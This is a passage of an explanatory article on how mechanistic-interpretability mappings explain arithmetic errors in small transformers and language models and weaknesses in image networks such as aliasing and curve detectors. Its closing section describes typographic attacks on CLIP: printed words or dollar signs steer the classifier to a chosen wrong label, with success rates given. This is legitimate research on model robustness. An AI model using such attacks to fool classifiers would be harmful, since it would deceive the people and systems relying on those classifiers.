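A circle with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, so the extra factor never falls below 0.027. Because it multiplies the scores of all answers equally, the right answer still comes first if the arithmetic is exact. But its lead over the others can shrink by 97 per cent, which leaves very little room for imprecision elsewhere in the network. The formula therefore identifies the pairs most at risk, but it doesn't show that the network will get them wrong.

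Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the Pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, consistent with the formula. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent, though a footnote gives 99.7 per cent for the three main circles. The Clock network was right every time with three circles.

The additional circles help because each one places different pairs of inputs opposite each other. For the Pizza network's three main circles, k is 17, 3 and 44. If a and b differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. A fault that makes one circle useless therefore has much less effect on the whole network, and anyone who mapped only one circle would predict far too many errors.

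A wrong mapping can still account for much of the variation in a network's output scores. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounts for about 99 per cent of that variation. The Clock formula accounts for about 75 per cent, even though it does not predict the weak pairs.

The more recent *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks follow the same algorithm if it is described abstractly enough. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the answer, and together the groups single it out. This helps explain why both networks succeed, but a description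 that covers both has to leave out the factor that makes opposite numbers difficult for only one of them.

### Carries that travel too far

Ordinary addition is a better test because the mapped network makes mistakes on it. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. People usually start with the units and carry to the left, but the network has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first.

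According to the mapping, the network computes each of the middle digits separately. One head adds the two digits in the column and keeps only the last digit of the sum. A second head checks whether the next column to the right adds up to less than 9, exactly 9 or at least 10. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so a third head checks whether the column after that adds up to at least 10. The MLP layer then looks up the digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations.

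This procedure looks only two columns to the right, so it misses a carry that starts further away. In 445 + 555, the units add up to 10, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry should travel from the units to the thousands and produce 1000. For the thousands digit, the network checks the hundreds and then the tens, but not the units, so it misses the carry and writes 0. The other digits are correct, and the answer is 0000.

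Quirke and Barez report that the network has a high loss on such sums but handles short chains such as 45 + 55 well. They write that analysis predicted this weakness and experiments confirmed it. Part of the prediction came from analyzing addition itself, though. Before examining the heads, they list the subtasks that any correct method must perform, and handling chains of 9s is the most complex. The mapping adds an explanation of why this network fails on these chains and a prediction of how long a chain must be for it to fail.

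That prediction is less certain than it looks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give 0901 as the one-layer network's answer to 555 + 446, where the original mapping predicts 0001. The answer 0901 is what a network would produce if it looked only one column to the right:

| Sum | Right answer | Looking one column back | Looking two columns back |
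|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 046 | 0091 | 0091 | 0091 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0000 | 0100 |
| 445 + 555 | 1000 | 0900 | 0000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 |

The network's overall accuracy, however, fits the procedure that looks back two columns much better than the one that looks back only one. On random five-digit numbers, looking back one column would get about 17 per cent of sums wrong, and looking back two would get only 1.35 per cent wrong. Quirke and colleagues put the one-layer network's accuracy at 99 per cent, though the comparison holds only if that figure refers to complete answers on random sums. Both procedures fail on long chains of carries, but they give different wrong answers, so one of them must be an inaccurate description of some of what the network does. Quirke and Barez also acknowledge that their original mapping did not establish how the network computes the first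 digits of the answer, and that they did not test whether the MLP layer works as a lookup.

Quirke and colleagues added more long chains to the training data, which made training faster but did not reduce the final loss. Adding heads to the single layer did not help either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. This fits the conclusion from the mapping that the network needs a way to pass a carry along, rather than more examples of carries.

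The repaired networks put each column into one of three classes. A sum of 10 or more always produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less never does, and a sum of 9 is uncertain. When a column is uncertain, the network uses the result of the next column to the right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are uncertain, but the units produce a carry, so the thousands digit is 1. This works for any number of uncertain columns in a row.

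Of the 46 networks that Quirke and colleagues trained for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Most of the networks trained only on subtraction were less accurate. The researchers found the same basic set of operations in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although different heads carried them out. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer networks the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second works out which positions receive a carry and applies it.

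These mappings can explain how the repaired networks handle carries, but probably not the few errors that remain. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 components in their mapping and replaced the outputs of the other 104 with averages. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it kept none when they preserved 48 randomly chosen components instead. The reduced network still fails on several sums in a hundred, so it can't be used to find out why the full network fails on a few in a million.

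### From a mapping to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a mapping to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the roughly 17 million possible sequences.

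The networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 49, 20, 3, 50 receives about 77 per cent of the attention and 49 almost all the rest. The hardest case for this mechanism should be a single 50 with three 49s, where 50 receives only 53 per cent.

Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7. This can cause errors only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of sequences. The networks' average error rate is 0.08 per cent, so most of their errors must have another cause.

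To obtain a guarantee, the researchers write a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They prove that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and it quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer.

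A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. For the sequence 20, 50, 7, 31, the proof therefore only needs to check sequences that keep 50 as the maximum and 31 in last place and contain at most one other number, either 20 or 7. If the network is right on all of them, it must be right on the original sequence; otherwise, the proof counts the original as wrong.

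Even shorter proofs need more of the mapping. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number, so the program can treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume the worst case for the group. It can also replace the attention calculation with a simpler one that keeps only this dependence on size. Whatever the simplification leaves out, the program assumes that it does as much harm as possible:

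| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Group the much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention and the path that bypasses it | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on what this leaves out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Reducing the work further makes the guarantee fall quickly. Gross and colleagues also found that, among certain proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention really depended almost only on size. The proof thus measures how accurate the mapping is as well as how reliable the network is.

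The 70.2 per cent guarantee leaves 29.8 per cent of sequences on which the proof can't rule out failure. Running the network on every sequence gives an error rate of 0.08 per cent, so at most about one in 370 of those sequences is a real error. Even for the second proof, the figure is at most about one in 60. If the shorter proofs were used to find faults, almost all the sequences they flagged would be false alarms.

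The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors compound. A network's attention depends on the product of several matrices (tables of weights). Suppose we remove the part we understand from each of four matrices, and each remainder is a 32-by-32 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in the product of the four remainders is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size 0.0001. Most of these terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.02. But without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 3.3.

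When Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices in this way, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a mapping could be right about everything important in a network and still not yield a useful guarantee.

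Later work has used compact proofs mostly to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied them to networks trained on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. It argues that earlier explanations of these networks are incomplete, and its own explanation led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than they did. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck for larger models is that proofs must be written by hand. It discusses building them from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share features across layers.

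Narrower claims are possible in larger networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a solver, a program that checks logical and numerical conditions, on a circuit that matches quotation marks in a network the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2. The solver confirmed that the circuit behaved as specified in all 1,280 cases. The guarantee covers one simple behaviour on a fixed list of cases.

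*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains a clear example of a mapping that explains a network's failures. The network has only 10 parameters (adjustable weights) and has to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. When the numbers x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ follow from the weights. These coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network can be wrong only when the two numbers differ by about that proportion or less.

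ARC used the coefficients to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for normally distributed numbers, very close to the measured rate. It also found weights that remove the error completely. They are all 1 or −1, and they make the two outputs x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

No network with far more than 10 parameters has been understood this fully. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, whereas the network for addition modulo 113 has over 200,000. ARC's standard is stricter, because an explanation must allow the network's accuracy to be calculated from its weights.

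The next network that ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons approximately compute, such as the maximum of all the numbers so far or of all but one. Using the same idea, ARC built a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, and it did not account for the error in its approximations, which grows as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore still cannot calculate why the trained network is wrong in nearly 5 per cent of cases.

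## What have mappings explained about language models' arithmetic mistakes?

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so a mapping has to separate it from everything else the network does. Arithmetic is still the best test of mapping on these models, because people already know the correct algorithms and can check every answer. Wrong answers are also informative. For example, a model that answers 52 to 28 + 34 has probably made a different kind of mistake from one that answers 63.

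The models in these studies are small or old by current standards, and today's frontier models are far better at mathematics. The findings are therefore about how models do arithmetic, not how well current models do it.

### Errors of exactly ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. All three receive each of these numbers as a single token, unlike the small addition networks, which received the digits separately.

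Inside these models, the activations for a number form a kind of helix. One part grows steadily with the number, like the position along a spring. The other parts go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with period 10, 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so that circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

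To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took a sum with a different first number, patched in the activation for the number a, and measured how much the logit of the correct a + b rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A helix with nine terms raised it by 7.21, more than nine principal components (6.13) or a polynomial (3.09). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the helix is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

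According to the mapping, GPT-J adds by rotation, much like the networks for modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle layers perform the rotation, which is the central step in the mapping.

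GPT-J got 1,950 sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent exactly 10 too high. Lost carries are the obvious explanation for the answers that were 10 too low, but they don't seem to account for most of them. If they did, these errors would come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, as only 45 per cent of all digit pairs do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. With roughly 450 or more errors that were 10 too low, they would probably have detected a large effect.

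The helix suggests another explanation. Suppose that the four circles count equally and that each scores candidate answers by a cosine, as in modular addition:

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
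| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the correct answer on three of the four circles. No other wrong answer is closer, apart from those roughly 100 away, which the steadily growing part of the helix can rule out. GPT-J's logits are less regular than these cosines, but they most often rise and fall with a period of 10. They also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

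The same table shows that the circles help separate neighbouring numbers, since an answer off by only 1 scores far below the right one. On a straight line, neighbours are so close together that a small imprecision is enough to confuse them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20 per cent of the time, against more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. The helix thus protects the model against errors of 1 but not against errors of 10.

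The researchers were explaining errors they had already seen, but their explanation is fairly good because it accounts for the particular wrong answers and they tested a rival explanation. They did not try to fix the errors. One obvious experiment would be to strengthen the signal with period 100 and see whether the errors of 10 disappear. Their patching experiments, like the exchanges in BERT, used only examples that the model gets right, which limits what they show about its errors.

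### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded instead that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics".

Activation patching on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network write the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the circuit made up of these heads and layers reached a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get most answers right.

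The researchers then plotted when each of these neurons is active. Many follow a simple rule. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on only one of the operands, such as whether it is even. No rule singles out 158, but the model outputs it if enough of the rules that apply raise its logit.

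An automated procedure assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the inputs that activate the neuron and those the rule covers was above 0.6. This is a lenient standard for studying mistakes, because the inputs on which a neuron departs from its rule may be the ones the model gets wrong.

When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which their rule applies fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose rules fit a particular problem also lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit.

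If a model's answer comes from something like a vote among rules, it could be wrong because too few rules apply or because those that apply give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules is not the cause, but total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

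This is weak evidence about failure. The difference is slight, it is an average over 100 problems, and lower support for the right answer is roughly what one would expect of any mechanism that gives a wrong one. Comparing it with the support for the answer the model gave would have been more useful. The mapping explains known errors only in outline and does not predict which problems the model will get wrong or what its wrong answers will be. It also did not lead to a repair. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require changes to training and architecture, rather than adjustments to the activations of a finished model.

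### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same models at different levels. We would expect a neuron to respond to even numbers if it uses the circle with period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could depend on the slowest circle and the steadily growing part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the helix. Replacing the real values with these formulas preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

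The two accounts do conflict about the order of steps, however. To add by rotation, a model must build a representation of a + b and then read the answer from it, whereas a bag of heuristics has no such sequence. The evidence for rotation is strongest in GPT-J. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b has less effect on the answer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified procedure. The helix also does worse than principal components on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder. So rotation may describe addition well in some models, while a looser set of rules may handle the rest of the arithmetic.

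Neither account includes a carry. This may be why the benchmark discussed earlier found so little trace of one in Llama-3.1.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labor in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. These paths are consistent with both earlier accounts, since the last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the rough size to the slower parts of the helix or to rules about ranges.

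The two paths also suggest a weakness. An estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But if the estimate is 88, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 10 too low. This is the most common error in GPT-J. The trace covers a sum that Haiku got right, so it doesn't show that Haiku makes this mistake.

The mapping does explain a different failure, which is that Haiku misdescribes how it adds. When asked how it found an answer, Haiku describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. A model can presumably learn to explain addition from human-written text without learning to add that way, in which case its explanation is poor evidence of where its arithmetic will fail.

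### Why models accept a wrong sum

A model that adds correctly can still accept an incorrect solution as valid. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied this in *The Validation Gap* (2025), using four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and judged whether they were valid. Some solutions had an error in either the equation or the final sentence.

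The researchers looked for the connections that matter for this judgment and found that less than 0.1 per cent of them reproduced almost all of the effect. Many of the important ones involve attention heads in the lower and middle layers. When these heads process the final sentence, they attend strongly to the digits of the equation's result if they match the digits in the sentence. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. (Other heads respond when the digits differ.)

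Comparing two numbers is an operation with an obvious blind spot, because the numbers can agree and both be wrong. The researchers therefore predicted that the models would struggle with "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and they were right. The table shows how often each model rejected the wrong solution and also accepted the correct version of it:

| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final sentence | Same error in both |
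|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

Here, a mapping predicted new errors. The most striking case is the Qwen model trained for mathematics, which is almost always right when the numbers disagree and almost always wrong when they agree.

All four models can add 5 and 8, since they give the right result every time they have to complete the equation themselves. But they compute the result mostly in the upper layers, after the lower and middle layers have already checked the equation. In line with this, probes could recover the correct result only from the upper layers in three of the models. In Phi-3-Mini, probes also had some success in the middle layers, and that model caught the most repeated errors. This fits the explanation that the result usually comes too late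 for the check, although it is only one model.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B) with the patterns those heads have when only the equation is wrong. All four models then caught many more of the repeated errors. As a control, the researchers changed randomly chosen heads. However, they multiplied the new patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. Attention weights normally add up to one, so this gave the heads more influence than they ever have in ordinary use. The experiment shows that the heads can change a model's verdict, but it doesn't measure how much they normally affect it.

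Their repair passes the model's own result to the stage that does the check. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the activations that layer 22 produces at the first digit of the stated result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. All the sums lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong. By layer 22 the network has computed what the second digit should be, and adding the activations to layer 1 makes this available before the check. Accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81 per cent (apparently percentage points), with little loss on solutions where only the equation was wrong. Accuracy also improved significantly in the other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini, but not in Llama-3.2.

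The fix worked in three models, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. It isn't practical yet, because the researchers had to know which tokens contained the result.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication fails in a different way, because a network may never learn it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. After standard training, it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of complete answers. A network with 12 layers did no better.

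The network writes its answer starting with the units. To see what this requires, take 12 × 34:

1. The units are 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8.
2. The tens are 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the next digit is 0, with 1 to carry.
3. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4.

To compute 12 × 34 = 408, add each column's products to the carry from the previous column. This gives running values of 8, 10 and 4, each of which determines the current digit and the next carry. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four new products and on a carry that depends on six others. A model trained in the standard way soon gets the two lowest digits and the highest one right, and later the third-lowest, but it never learns the four in between.

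A network of the same size can learn the task perfectly if the training examples at first include the written steps. Bai and colleagues removed a few tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer were left. They found that heads in the trained network's first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about the pair at earlier positions in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for the next digit. The stored information is a weighted sum of the two digits' representations, which identifies the pair but is not their product, so the mapping leaves part of the multiplication unexplained.

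A probe could also read the running value much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one. But a network need not use what a probe can read, as Darade and Thorat (2026) illustrate in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers to find a given digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counted from zero on the right, a person could find the digit by dividing N by B to the power D, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing the result by B.

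In Darade and Thorat's study, the networks were right on 99.83 per cent of the test problems, so there was no failure to explain. Probes could read the quotient almost perfectly at the position that holds D, though some of the quantities were quite readable even before training. Darade and Thorat then replaced the values that the output positions read from there with those from another problem. If the other problem had a different N or B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient would have been different. If it had a different D, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The output therefore takes only D from that position.

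Bai and colleagues had stronger evidence than a probe, because they used their diagnosis to fix the network. They returned to standard training without written steps, but also trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running value at each digit. The two-layer network then reached 99 per cent accuracy. The mapping had therefore helped the researchers choose a fix as well as explain a known failure. They acknowledge that the fix only suits multiplication. Its success is also less conclusive than it looks, since showing a network the correct intermediate values might help with many hard calculations, whatever the original obstacle was.

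Bai and colleagues call that obstacle long-range dependency, meaning that each digit depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication only requires interactions between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, learned the rule for updating a cell. When Wei applied the rule repeatedly, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

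Wei accepts that the dependency is real for a transformer that reads the digits in a row, so the explanation of why Bai and colleagues' network fails can still be right, but it doesn't show that multiplication is hard for every kind of network. The grid also makes the task much easier, because it already contains the pairwise products the transformer had to learn to find. Wei's training, like the repair by Bai and colleagues, also supplied correct intermediate values, which standard training on questions and answers does not.

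## What have mappings revealed about the weaknesses of image networks?

Researchers mapping an image network already know some of its operations, because its designers chose them. The first layer of a convolutional network, for example, always applies filters, and training only sets their weights. The long-established theory of filtering and sampling describes what such operations lose, so an expert can sometimes recognise a fault in an early layer by looking at it.

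### A sampling fault in the first layer

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues' convolutional network, now called AlexNet, set a record on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined the network's layers to find ways to improve it. They displayed the first layer's filters as small pictures. For the second layer, they traced strong activations back to the pixels to see which patterns had caused them.

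"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" reported two problems in AlexNet. The first layer's filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second layer contained aliasing, distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart. The aliasing arose because the first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). According to the sampling theorem, a repeating pattern needs more than two samples per repeat, so a stride of 4 cannot properly represent stripes that repeat every eight pixels or less.

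When stripes repeat every five pixels, a filter with a stride of 4 samples them at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which are 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels into the pattern. The samples repeat only every 20 pixels, so the stripes look four times as wide in the layer's output. A stride of 2 gives two and a half samples per repeat, which is enough to avoid this.

To remove the distortions they had found in the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The distortions disappeared. The right class was missing from the top five predictions for 18.1 per cent of test pictures in their copy of AlexNet, and for 16.5 per cent in the new network. Better sampling may not account for the whole improvement, because they also added connections in three later layers and their comparison does not separate the changes.

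Zhang (2019) showed in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* that aliasing remained a problem in later networks. One source is max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each small window and usually moves the window two positions at a time. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves by one pixel, the values are paired differently and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

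Zhang treats max-pooling as two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which causes no trouble when the picture moves. The second discards every other result, and the sampling theorem applies to this step. The standard remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it, so Zhang put a small blur between the two operations. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the two results above become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

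The theory also predicts which shifts are harmless. After one stage that keeps every second result, a shift of two pixels moves the output without otherwise changing it, but a shift of one pixel may change it. The shift must be a multiple of four after two such stages, eight after three, and so on. Zhang measured this in VGG, a network with five pooling stages, and found that the layers before the first pooling stage followed every shift exactly and that the required multiple doubled at each stage.

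The blur made networks more consistent on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, the chance that it gave the same answer for two shifted versions of a picture rose by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised that chance by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected, since blurring discards information.

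Other researchers had already found by testing that small shifts could change a network's answer, so the theory explained a known weakness. Testing does not always reveal the problem, though. Zeiler and Fergus had moved five pictures up and down and judged their network's output to be stable. The theory also showed where the blur belongs, whereas earlier work had mostly treated blurring and max-pooling as alternatives.

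### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Filtering and pooling are built into the network, but training determines what its neurons detect. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the classifier with the wheel and car detectors. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. The researchers drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the strongest activations came from photographs with clear curves in the right orientation.

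Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. They are also far more common, and many come from photographs without an obvious curve. For the neuron they studied most closely, the researchers estimated that clear and imperfect curves together account for 55 per cent of its expected activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some of the photographs labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves.

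A year later, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues explained in *Curve Circuits* (2021) how the network builds these neurons. The earliest layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and short curves, and the curve neurons combine those into longer curves. To test this, they wrote a program that fills in the weights of an artificial network from scratch. Its curve neurons respond to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the trained ones do, but they handle colour and texture less well.

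Rebuilding a stage is a demanding test, because a vague description is not enough to set the weights. Success still does not prove that the trained network works the same way, since different weights can do the same job, as with ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number. The evidence is stronger for the curve detectors, because the researchers derived the design from the trained weights and compared individual neurons.

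The mapping explains some false positives in curve detection. A neuron that detects a curve by combining lines should also respond to an angle if one side of the angle runs along that curve. Drawn angles did trigger a response, which was strongest when both sides fitted the curve.

The neurons also have a weakness that no one would expect from the description "curve detector". Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature can shift their activation by several standard deviations. The researchers discovered this only by drawing large numbers of slightly different curves, and they saw the same fragility in second-layer edge detectors. Mapping a stage onto an ideal operation reveals that operation's weaknesses, but the stage may have others where it departs from the ideal.

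The ten neurons may also be an incomplete set. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features, so studying only the clearly labelled neurons can miss part of the computation.

### Written words that override objects

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, combines an image network with a text network. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user supplies the possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose numbers best match the photograph's.

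In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some neurons in the image network respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to words and symbols related to money, such as "cheap" and the dollar sign.

The money neuron suggests a way to fool a simple classifier built on CLIP. Such a classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the money neuron has a large positive weight for the class "piggy bank", dollar signs raise that class's score just as a real piggy bank would, because the classifier receives only the activation and not what caused it. Someone who writes dollar signs across a photograph of a dog should therefore be able to make the classifier output "piggy bank", and OpenAI's *Multimodal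 neurons* reports that this works.

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. They printed a piece of text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same places, which changed about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the intended wrong answer only when the text was present. Without added text, the classifier identified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly.

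| Added text | Intended wrong answer | Source of the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Looking at neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Trying out class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Looking at neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | Looking at neurons | 36.4% |

Here the mapping predicts both that the network will be wrong and which wrong answer it will give. Just covering part of a photograph would rarely make the network answer "waste container", so these rates are good evidence that the text has the expected effect.

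But the rates don't show how reliable the method is, because Goh and colleagues reported attacks that worked reasonably well without saying how many promising neurons led to failed attacks. They also found effective texts without looking at neurons, by trying short class names such as "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod". That search could not have produced "meow" or the dollar signs, which are not class names. A person might still have guessed them, especially after learning that CLIP responds to writing.

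The idea for the attacks seems to have come partly from CLIP's behaviour. According to the contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify pictures.

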